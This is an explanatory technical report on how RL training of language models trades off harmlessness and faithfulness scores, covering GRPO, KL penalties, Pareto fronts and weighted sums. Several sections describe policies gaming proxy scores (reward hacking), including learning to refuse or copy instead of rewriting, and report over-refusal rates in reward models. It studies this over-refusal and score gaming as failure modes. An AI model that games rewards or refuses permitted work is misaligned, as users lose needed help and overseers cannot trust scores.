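# How optimizers trade off a harmlessness score against a faithfulness score

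## The two scores and the policy trained on them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For language models, a program usually does the scoring, because even a small run needs more judgments than people could supply. Each run in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026), for example, drew 76,800 responses. Developers often train on two scores at once, one for harmlessness and one for faithfulness to the task. A chatbot should answer questions without helping anyone build a weapon, and a system that cleans up abusive comments should remove the abuse but keep the commenter's point. The model learns whatever behaviour produces the best combination of the two scores, which may not be what the developers intended.

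Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over outputs for each input, so the same comment may get a rewrite one time and a refusal the next. Developers report both tendencies in finished models. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A model that refused everything would turn away every harmful request but would be useless for harmless ones.

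### The harmlessness score

A harmlessness score measures how safe an output is, with safer outputs scoring higher. The simplest way to get one is to use a toxicity classifier. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained BERT, a small language model, on sentences labelled toxic or non-toxic, and used its estimate of the probability that a sentence is non-toxic as the score. This score depends only on the output, so a polite remark about the weather would score well even if the original comment was about something else.

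A safety reward model does the same job with a larger language model, which developers modify to produce a single number instead of text. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one for the reasoning model of the same name, using 106,000 prompts with responses that annotators had marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

A third option is a judge, a model that answers a fixed question about a response or grades it against a rubric. Lee and colleagues asked a commercial judge, Jev, whether a response meaningfully helps someone cause harm, and used one minus the probability of "yes" as the score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method for GPT-5, which grades each response against a written content policy. Full compliance scores 1, a severe violation scores 0, and borderline cases fall in between.

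Some scores are binary. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with three labels (safe, controversial, unsafe) and a reward that counts only "safe" as a success. With such a reward, a rewrite that only softens an insult may score no higher than one that leaves it unchanged.

### The faithfulness score

A faithfulness score measures how well an output keeps to its task. The criteria depend on the task, and the available measures can give the same output very different scores.

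A rewrite's faithfulness is usually measured by its similarity to the source text. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The score is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which reaches its maximum of 1 for an exact copy. Yu and colleagues used an encoder called Sentence-BERT to compare each rewrite with the original comment.

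For summaries, whether the source document supports each statement matters more than how similar the two texts are. "The drug worked" and "the drug did not work" are similar sentences, but a trial report that supports one contradicts the other. Conversely, a long report can fully support an accurate one-line summary even when an encoder measures fairly low similarity between them.

For chat models, the task is the user's request, and the faithfulness score becomes a helpfulness score. Yuan and colleagues score helpfulness from 0 to 1. A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. A refusal that does this can therefore score high, but a bare "I can't help with that" would not. Another developer's helpfulness score may reward different behaviour.

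In research on reasoning models, "faithfulness" refers to whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it actually reached its answer. This report does not use the word in that sense.

Which outputs get which score also matters. Yu and colleagues, like OpenAI, applied both scores to every output. Guo and colleagues instead sorted each general query into a safety set or a helpfulness set and used only the matching score. Lee and colleagues similarly split their prompts. They used the harm score for responses to harmful prompts, and for other prompts they gave a higher reward the less a response looked like a refusal. One version also added a helpfulness term for these other prompts. With a split like this, no single output involves a trade-off between the two scores. The scores still conflict because the same model weights handle both kinds of prompt, and a habit of refusing learned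 on one kind can carry over to the other.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Asking people to mark a response out of ten gives noisy results, and it is easier to ask which of two responses is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. As Lambert (2025) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b is

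P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices likely by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) for each pair. If the two scores are equal, the model's probability for the observed choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so pairs scored in the wrong order have the most influence on training.

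The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every response's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and they can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Anyone who adds such a score to a classifier's probability is choosing how much weight to give each, even if they don't notice.

The preferences can come from a language model instead of people. For their helpfulness model, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times with the order shuffled. They averaged the results and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They trained their safety model on individually labelled responses rather than pairs, so it is not a Bradley-Terry model.

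What a fitted score measures depends on the preference pairs it is trained on. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on a public dataset that separates helpfulness comparisons from harmlessness comparisons. One of their tests was XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that merely sound unsafe. The models trained only on harmlessness scored the refusal higher 98.7% of the time when refusing was right, but scored the answer higher only 5.8% of the time when answering was right. The score they learned was close to a refusal detector, though these are small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger ones may well discriminate better.

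Training one reward model on both kinds of pair did not solve the problem. Of the test items that at least one specialist model got right, the mixed models answered only 62% correctly on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. That is a reason to keep two separate scores, although doing so only postpones deciding how to weigh them.

### Four outputs for one abusive comment

A system that rewrites abusive comments might receive "Only an idiot would close the library on Sundays." The table lists four ways it might respond, with illustrative scores.

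| Output | Example | Harmlessness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | "Only an idiot would close the library on Sundays." | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Refusing | "I can't help with that." | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Clumsy rewrite | "Only a fool would change the hours." | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Good rewrite | "Closing the library on Sundays is a bad decision." | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The good rewrite is the only output anyone wants, but it doesn't get the highest score on either measure. Copying gets the highest faithfulness score, and refusing gets the highest harmlessness score. A policy can already copy and refuse when training starts, but it may have to learn to produce the good rewrite. Models do refuse in practice. When Yu and colleagues gave 671 toxic test comments to Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model, with instructions but no examples or further training, it refused 278 of them.

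Both columns hold *proxy scores*, which are automatic stand-ins for the quality people care about. All proxies make errors. Lee and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that human annotators had labelled harmful. An error rate like that may be tolerable in a filter, but it is more dangerous in training, because the policy is rewarded for every output that the proxy scores too highly. *Gaming* a proxy score, also known as reward hacking, means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. A policy can game the harmlessness score by refusing and the faithfulness score by copying.

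Lambert separates this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that games a score may do so just as well on new inputs, because the flaw is in the score itself. Usually, real quality improves for a while and then declines as the proxy score keeps rising. Guo and colleagues found that longer use of preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so they used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

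### One training step

Yu and colleagues built a system similar to the one in the example. They first fine-tuned a model on a small set of human rewrites so that it could attempt the task, then trained it with reinforcement learning using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization).

A step starts with sampling. The policy writes several outputs for the same comment, four in their experiment. Suppose they happen to be the four in the table. Each output then gets its two scores, and a formula combines them into one reward. The usual formula, according to *DVAO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one:

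R = w·s + (1 − w)·f

Here s is the harmlessness score, f is the faithfulness score and w lies between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues wrote their reward as λ·s + f, which is equivalent when w = λ/(1 + λ) because GRPO's next step cancels any constant factor. OpenAI instead multiplies its two scores. With w = 0.5, the reward is 0.525 for copying, 0.55 for refusing, 0.50 for the clumsy rewrite and 0.85 for the good rewrite.

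Next comes the *advantage*, a measure of how much better an output did than expected. GRPO takes the group's own average as the expectation:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.606 and the standard deviation is 0.142. The good rewrite gets an advantage of +1.72, refusing gets −0.40, copying gets −0.57 and the clumsy rewrite gets −0.75. The update makes every token, or word fragment, of the good rewrite more likely and the tokens of the other three less likely, each in proportion to its advantage.

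Suppose the policy had not found the good rewrite and the group held only the other three outputs. Refusing would get +1.22, copying 0 and the clumsy rewrite −1.22. The step would reinforce refusal and discourage the only real attempt at the task because of a reward gap of just 0.05, which becomes a large difference in advantage when divided by a tiny standard deviation. An advantage measures an output only against the others in its group, not against an absolute standard.

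GRPO simplifies PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm used to train many chat models. PPO gets its expectation from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to do without it. Both algorithms clip the update to limit how far a single batch can move the policy. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved a set proportion in the direction the advantage favours.

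Clipping limits each step but not the whole journey. For that, developers add a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model it started from. The charge is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y for input x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's. An output that the reference model produced 10% of the time and the policy now produces 80% of the time contributes log 8, or about 2.1. PPO normally subtracts the charge from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the training loss. A coefficient β sets its size.

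Lambert derives the optimal policy under such a penalty. It gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(R/β), so it reweights the reference model by reward. Suppose the reference model copies 30% of the time, refuses 30%, produces a clumsy rewrite 39% and a good one 1%. With w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the good rewrite 21% of the time and still refuses 31% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises the good rewrite to 87%. A strong penalty thus preserves the reference model's behavior, including its faults, while a weak one leaves more room for gaming. In practice β varies widely. Shao and colleagues used 0.04, and Lee and colleagues used 0.001. Lambert describes the penalty as part of most training on human preferences in 2026, though many recipes for reasoning models now omit it.

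### The Pareto front

With two scores, there is often no single best output. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives the standard definition of dominance, in which one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of attainable score pairs that no other attainable pair dominates. On the front, neither score can rise without the other falling.

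Among the four outputs, the good rewrite dominates the clumsy one, with 0.90 against 0.50 for harmlessness and 0.80 against 0.50 for faithfulness. No output dominates any of the other three, so copying, refusing and the good rewrite are all on the front. An output on the front can still be poor, because being there means only that raising one score would lower the other. A policy that always refuses, for example, could gain a lot of faithfulness by giving up a little harmlessness. The weight w is meant to determine which point on the front training aims for, but a weighted sum cannot reach every point there.

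## Which policies a weighted sum can select

Most research on training language models with several rewards combines them into a single number, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). *SAW* (2026), which proposes weights that change during training, describes fixed weights as standard practice. A fixed weighted sum is convenient because it lets developers use ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. But it also rules out some policies, whatever value of w the developer picks. Which ones it rules out depends on whether the policy may randomize.

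### A line sliding outward

Each output is a point on a graph, with its harmlessness score s on the horizontal axis and its faithfulness score f on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted sum w·s + (1 − w)·f lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). A higher sum corresponds to a parallel line further up and to the right. The best output lies on the furthest of these lines that still contains an attainable point.

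The weight w sets the slope of the line, which is the exchange rate between the two scores. One point of harmlessness is worth one point of faithfulness at w = 0.5 and nine points at w = 0.9. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) compare the weights to market prices and the scores to quantities of minerals produced by a mine in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

The last point the sliding line touches is the best output for that weight, and it always lies on the edge of the *convex hull*, the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A point in a dent between two others is never the last one touched, even if neither of the others dominates it. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner with three possible sites. One has only the first mineral, one has only the second, and a poorer site has both. If the mixed site is poor enough, no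 pair of prices makes it the most profitable, though the owner may still prefer it because it serves both kinds of client.

The four outputs from the library example show both cases. Their rewards are:

- copying: 1 − 0.95w
- refusing: 0.1 + 0.9w
- clumsy rewrite: 0.5
- good rewrite: 0.8 + 0.1w

The good rewrite scores higher than copying when w is above about 0.19 and higher than refusing when w is below 0.875. That range is wide, so a developer whose policy can already produce good rewrites hardly needs to tune the weight.

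If the policy has not yet learned to produce the good rewrite, copying wins when w is below 0.486 and refusing wins when w is above it. At the crossover both score 0.538, while the clumsy rewrite still scores only 0.5. It never wins because, on a plot of the two measures, it lies below the line joining copying and refusing. A slightly better attempt that scored 0.55 on both measures would win, but only for weights between 0.474 and 0.5. A developer who wanted to encourage early attempts at the task would have to choose a weight in that narrow range without knowing where it was.

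### Policies that randomize

The policies so far always produce the same output, but a language model samples its outputs, so it can copy sometimes and refuse at other times. Its expected scores are then weighted averages of the two outputs' scores, so they lie on the straight line between the two points. A policy that copies half the time and refuses half the time has an expected harmlessness of 0.525 and an expected faithfulness of 0.55, both higher than the clumsy rewrite's 0.50. Any policy that copies between 45% and 52% of the time, and otherwise refuses, also beats the rewrite on both scores. The clumsy rewrite is therefore not on the Pareto front of expected scores once randomizing is allowed.

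Roijers and colleagues trace this observation to a 1982 example by White, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the third action is not dominated by always taking either of the others. But an agent that picks the first or the second with equal probability averages 1.5 on each objective, which beats the third action on both. They conclude that if randomizing is acceptable, it is enough to find policies that are best under some weight and then mix them.

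Mixing in this sense means choosing one complete policy at the start and sticking to it. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy instead randomizes separately at each state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the expected score vectors attainable this way form a convex set, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. Every point on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some weighted sum. For years, researchers had believed that the set was not convex and that no weighted sum could reach some parts of the front.

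Their result assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and an endless task in which later rewards count for less. One proof uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. The attainable occupancy measures satisfy a set of linear equations, so they form a convex set, and expected scores are linear in them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved a matching result for tasks of fixed length in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, where the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. This setting fits text generation more closely. A state would be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and both the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite.

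In practice, though, a developer who varies w will not find most of those points because, as Lu and colleagues point out, almost every weight selects a corner of the set. In the example without the good rewrite, the optimal policy always copies at w = 0.48 and always refuses at w = 0.49. The mixtures in between are optimal only at the exact crossover, where they all earn 0.538, so the reward does not favour one mixture over another. Qiu and colleagues call this a lack of control over the solution. The problem is worse with algorithms that tend towards deterministic policies, as most do according to Lu and colleagues.

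Training on many different inputs makes the jump more gradual. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, studied tasks that run forever and count all rewards equally. They assumed finitely many states and actions, and that every policy settles into a single recurring set of states. In their setting, the deterministic policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state, and a policy on the edge between them randomizes only there. We can extend their result to this problem by inference, treating each abusive comment as one state. As w rises, the optimal policy would then switch from copying to refusing one comment at a time, each at its own threshold. The average scores over the whole dataset would change in small steps and look like a smooth trade-off, even though nearly every comment would still be either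 copied or refused outright.

### Average scores and individual outputs

A coin flip between copying and refusing has better expected scores than the clumsy rewrite, but each user gets either the original insult or a refusal. Neither is useful to someone who wanted the comment cleaned up. The clumsy rewrite is also poor, but it softens the insult and keeps some of the point.

A weighted sum does not reward consistency, because the expected value of w·s + (1 − w)·f depends only on the expected values of s and f. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the training objective for language models as a weighted sum of expected rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Ignoring the penalty, a policy whose every output scored s = 0.525 and f = 0.55 would earn the same expected reward as the coin flip.

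In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) distinguish two goals that people often confuse. One is to average each score over many episodes and then combine the averages. The other is to combine the scores within each episode and then average the results. They give medical treatment as an example where the second goal is appropriate, since each patient goes through it once. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, but a nonlinear rule, such as taking the lower of the two scores, can give very different results. For the coin flip, the lower of the two average scores is 0.525, but the lower score for a single output is 0.05 when it copies and 0.10 when it refuses.

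In their worked example, Space Traders, a ship must deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow and safe route, a faster route with a 10% risk of failure, or a teleporter with a 15% risk. The goal is to minimize travel time while succeeding on more than 88% of trips. The best deterministic policy takes the faster route out and the safe route back, succeeding 90% of the time with an average time of 14.5. No weighted sum selects this policy, because a mixture of two others beats it on both measures. On 65% of trips the ship teleports out and takes the safe route back, and on the rest it takes the safe route both ways, which gives 90.25% success and an average time of 13.2. Individual trips vary much more under the mixture, however, since about a third take 22 units of time and the others each carry a 15% risk of failure. Vamplew and colleagues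 note that a more consistent policy would suit many applications better, and Roijers and colleagues argue that choosing a patient's treatment at random may be inappropriate.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Everything above leaves out the KL penalty, which changes both the optimal policy and how it responds to the weight. For a single input, training with the penalty maximizes

Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

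where the sums run over all outputs y and the probabilities π(y) add up to one. Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one output to another. The objective changes in proportion to the difference between the two outputs in the quantity

R(y) − β·log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

At the optimum no such move can help, so this quantity must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives the formula that Lambert derives, here with its constant written out:

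π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on the probabilities. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the solution is unique. It rewrites the whole objective as β·log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*, and that divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

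With a weighted sum as the reward, the probability of each output is proportional to

π_ref(y)·e^(w·s/β)·e^((1−w)·f/β)

Each score multiplies the reference probability by its own factor. The table shows this calculation for w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, starting from a reference model that copies most of the time.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward R | e^(R/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
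| Copying | 0.60 | 0.525 | 191 | 114.3 | 47% |
| Refusing | 0.25 | 0.550 | 245 | 61.2 | 25% |
| Clumsy rewrite | 0.14 | 0.500 | 148 | 20.8 | 8% |
| Good rewrite | 0.01 | 0.850 | 4,915 | 49.1 | 20% |

The good rewrite's probability rises from 1% to 20%, but the optimal policy still copies almost half the time. At this β, no value of w raises the good rewrite above about 22% or makes it the most likely output, even though it has the highest reward for every w between 0.19 and 0.875. It started out 60 times less likely than copying, and the reward gap is too small relative to β to make up for that. Lowering β helps far more than changing w, as it did in the earlier example, so a developer who sees a policy copying too much may need to adjust β instead of w.

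The optimal policy in the table has expected harmlessness of 0.50 and faithfulness of 0.69. Always producing the good rewrite would score 0.90 and 0.80, so the penalized optimum is well inside the Pareto front of the raw scores. The penalty effectively makes closeness to the reference model a third objective, which creates a different front.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF* that with a KL penalty, each weight has exactly one optimal policy, and varying the weight from 0 to 1 covers the whole front. Their result requires every state to have some chance of occurring. Lu and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar effect by adding a reward for randomness, which rounds off the flat edges of the attainable set.

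In the three-output example, without the good rewrite and with β still at 0.1, the probability of refusing is 7% at w = 0.4, 31% at w = 0.5 and 70% at w = 0.6. It now rises gradually instead of switching suddenly at w = 0.486. The policy is still mostly a blend of copying and refusing. The probability of the clumsy rewrite never exceeds 11%, which is less than the 14% it had in the reference model.

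Equal changes in the weight w also don't produce equal changes in the outcome. For a one-step problem like this one, Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the policy moves along the front as w changes. The speed is the variance of s − f over the policy's outputs, divided by β and multiplied by a factor between 0.71 and 1. The policy therefore moves fastest where its outputs are most split between very harmless and very faithful ones, and a smaller β can again make it nearly jump.

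Uneven spacing also appeared in a language model. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small chat model, was trained to summarize Reddit posts using one reward for summary quality and another for factual faithfulness, with β = 0.05. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was about six times the smallest. Each gap was measured on batches of only 64 prompts, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Neither reward was a harmlessness score, but the uneven spacing follows from the general formula, so it should also occur when one of the rewards is.

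As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the output with the highest weighted sum. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that this makes the policy a poor choice for anyone who would have picked a different weight. A policy trained at w = 0.5 to produce only the good rewrite scores 0.895 when judged at w = 0.95, where refusing would score 0.955.

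### Equal weights and equal importance

Setting w = 0.5 treats the two scores as equally important only if one point means the same thing on both scales, and there is rarely any reason to expect that.

Suppose the developer replaces the sentence encoder with one that finds all texts on a topic fairly similar, so that the faithfulness score becomes 0.9 + 0.1·f. Copying now scores 1.00 for faithfulness, the good rewrite 0.98, the clumsy one 0.95 and a refusal 0.91. The outputs keep the same order, and both scores still lie between 0 and 1. But at w = 0.5, refusing gets a total of 0.955 and the good rewrite gets 0.940, so refusing wins. Shrinking the differences in faithfulness to a tenth has the same effect as raising w from 0.5 to 0.91 on the original scale.

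Adding a constant to a score doesn't change which policy is optimal, because only the differences between outputs' scores matter. In a reward model fitted to preferences, the size of those differences depends on how consistent the judges were and how long the model was trained. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on R/β, so multiplying both scores by ten preserves their relative weight but has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

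A common remedy is to divide each score by its standard deviation. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) estimates the standard deviations on about 5% of the training set and weights each reward by the inverse. It then doubles the weight of the reward for covering the right topics, on the grounds that topic coverage matters more than length. Inverse weighting based on the reference model's outputs in the table would give the compressed faithfulness score a weight of 0.91 and harmlessness 0.09, and the good rewrite would win again.

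SAW compares scores by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant does. The ratio suits probabilities, which have a meaningful zero, but is a poor fit for Bradley-Terry scores, whose zero is arbitrary and whose mean may be close to zero.

Rescaling the scores to equal spread is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't make them equally important. Someone still has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a given gain in harmlessness, as the doubled topic weight shows. The spread also depends on what the policy currently produces, so weights calibrated at the start of training may be wrong later. Even well-calibrated weights may have less influence than expected. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, models often maximize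 it "regardless of the assigned weights", which is a problem of training dynamics rather than scale.

### When a weighted sum really does miss trade-offs

The theorems of Lu and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues imply that the Pareto front of expected scores has no non-convex regions, provided that the policy can be any distribution over outputs. Papers on language-model training often cite such regions as a reason to abandon fixed weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) says that linear scalarization "provably fails to capture non-convex regions of the Pareto front", and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) make similar statements. These statements are correct for any front that has such regions.

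*Dynamic Reward Weighting*, the first of these papers, also argues that sampling makes the relationship between a model's parameters and its scores highly non-convex. That is true, but it doesn't show that the set of attainable scores is non-convex. Jiang and colleagues' problem, for example, is non-convex in the policy but convex in occupancy measures, and the attainable scores are the same either way. A non-convex relationship does make the optimum harder to find, since training may stall before reaching it. Changing the weights during training might help with that, but the benefit would come from improving the search and wouldn't depend on the shape of the set of attainable scores.

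The original claim holds in two situations. The first is when the policy has to be deterministic. Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can then miss Pareto-optimal policies, such as the clumsy rewrite. Developers can create this situation without meaning to. If a system trained to the optimum in the table always returned its single most likely output, it would copy every time and lose its 20% chance of a good rewrite. A rule that the same comment must always get the same treatment would also prevent mixing on that comment, though the policy could still copy some comments and refuse others.

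The second case is when the model is too small to represent every policy. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) studies a simple example, a linear network that learns several regression tasks through one shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once. If it has fewer, the tasks have to share limited capacity, and the attainable results can form several curved surfaces that meet in a valley. In an example with three tasks, the most balanced Pareto-optimal solution lies at the bottom of that valley, where no weighted sum can reach it. Experiments on a real dataset agreed with the theory.

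It is less clear how far this applies to two scores. In Hu and colleagues' model with a shared layer of width one, the condition for avoiding these valleys always holds for two tasks, so the failure requires at least three. Language models are also nonlinear and far larger. Still, a small model, or one in which training adjusts only a few added parameters, may be unable to handle each kind of comment in the way that is best for that kind. The convexity theorems then no longer apply to the policies it can represent.

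Hu and colleagues suggest randomization as a remedy. For a rewriting system, a developer could train two models with different weights and send each comment to one of them at random. Depending on the probabilities used, the expected scores could fall anywhere on the straight line between the two models' scores, even if the models were small. But each user would still get only one model's rewrite of a comment.

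## How training favours the score that is easier to raise

Even when the good rewrite has the highest weighted sum of the two scores, training can produce a policy that refuses. The policy learns only from outputs it samples during training, so training almost never reinforces an output that the policy almost never produces. Whether each score rises or falls during training depends on how the two scores vary across the outputs the policy does produce.

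### The change in each score after a small step

Suppose a training step maximizes the expected combined reward R minus a charge for moving away from the current policy p. This is the same problem as training with a KL penalty, except that the current policy takes the place of the reference model. The solution has the same form:

p⁺(y) = p(y)·e^(η·R(y)) / Z

Here η, the size of the step, takes the place of 1/β. When η is small, e^(η·R(y)) is close to 1 + η·R(y), and Z is close to 1 + η·R̄, where R̄ is the average reward under p. Dividing one by the other gives

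p⁺(y) ≈ p(y)·[1 + η·(R(y) − R̄)]

Outputs with above-average rewards gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying both sides by some score m(y) and adding up over all outputs gives the new average of that score. Subtracting the old average leaves

change in average m ≈ η·Cov(m, R)

Lu and Jiang derive this *covariance law* in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. A score rises if the outputs with higher combined rewards also tend to score higher on it, and falls if they tend to score lower. The combined reward cannot fall, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative.

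With the weighted sum R = w·s + (1 − w)·f, the law becomes

- change in s ≈ η·[w·Var(s) + (1 − w)·Cov(s, f)]
- change in f ≈ η·[(1 − w)·Var(f) + w·Cov(s, f)]

Variation in a score always helps that score rise. A negative covariance between the two scores tends to lower both, and the covariance is strongly negative for a policy that mostly copies or refuses.

For the reference model that copies 60% of the time, refuses 25%, writes a clumsy rewrite 14% and a good one 1%, harmlessness has a variance of 0.166, faithfulness has a variance of 0.150, and their covariance is −0.155. At w = 0.5, the first step raises harmlessness by about 0.005η and lowers faithfulness by about 0.003η, even though a policy that always produced the good rewrite would score much higher on both. Both scores rise on the first step only if w is between about 0.484 and 0.491, a tiny part of the range in which the good rewrite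 has the highest reward.

With exact updates, faithfulness would fall only temporarily. Each step would increase the good rewrite's probability by a larger factor than any other output's, and faithfulness would start to rise again once the good rewrite was common enough. But GRPO learns only from the outputs it samples. When the good rewrite has a probability of 1%, about 96% of groups of four don't contain it. In those groups, refusing has the highest reward whenever it appears, so GRPO reinforces it, as in the earlier group of three.

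Lu and Jiang also describe a simpler case, in which the policy produces only two outputs and the combined reward prefers the one that is worse on some objective. Copying and refusing fit this description at w = 0.5, with faithfulness as the objective. Let p be the probability of refusing. Each step adds 0.025η to the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and the covariance between faithfulness and the reward is

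p·(1 − p)·(1.00 − 0.10)·(0.525 − 0.550)

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so at every step faithfulness falls towards 0.10 while the combined reward rises towards 0.55.

The derivation leaves out clipping. Lu and Jiang prove that if clipping removes little enough of the update, a score that would rise without clipping does not fall with it.

### Nine algorithms and several base models

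To find out how often one objective improves at another's expense, Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives. Five combine the rewards: fixed equal weights, weights that change during training, a Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization (which emphasizes the objective furthest from its target) and PAMA, which solves for new weights as training proceeds. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, combine each objective's gradient.

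The main experiments trained three small models on maths problems, with separate rewards for a correct answer, a short response and a clear layout. Lu and Jiang counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another objective improved. Interference occurred in 18 of 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models and 1 of 10 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, including runs with their own method, described below. Accuracy declined in all 19 runs that showed interference.

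The base model thus mattered more than the algorithm. Larger models differed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base.

Unstable training could also cause a decline in accuracy, so Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. Its accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak and finished at 0.535. With all three rewards at equal weights, accuracy fell 0.141 from its peak and finished at 0.359, so most of the decline came from training on the rewards together. The cosine similarity between the objectives' gradients was mostly zero or slightly positive, so a developer who checked only for conflicting gradients would have missed the problem.

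For the difference between base models, Lu and Jiang offer a theoretical explanation. Under certain assumptions, the expected combined reward V satisfies

½·‖gradient of V‖² ≥ μ·(best V − current V)

If μ is positive, the gradient can vanish only where V is at its best, so training cannot stall anywhere else. The formula for μ gives a larger value when the policy already assigns a high probability to the best output and when the updates for different tokens reinforce one another. This fits the intuition that a model that sometimes produces good rewrites is easier to train than one that almost never does. But the formula contains terms that require too much computation for modern language models, so nobody has checked it directly against these results. A positive μ guarantees progress only on the combined reward, so one of the scores could still fall.

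The sign of the covariance predicted some declines and missed others. In a test of instruction following, a helpfulness score based on word count had a negative covariance with the combined reward on 42% of training prompts, and it fell by 0.04 over training. In a news summarization task, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, yet its covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, which an average over the whole run can easily hide. The law describes one step at a time and does not predict where training will end up.

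### Raising the weight of a lagging score

Lu and Jiang turned the covariance law into a training method called COVER. It keeps a running average of each score's covariance with the clipped advantage, which approximates how much the current updates raise that score. If the average falls below a target, COVER multiplies the score's weight by a factor that grows with the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

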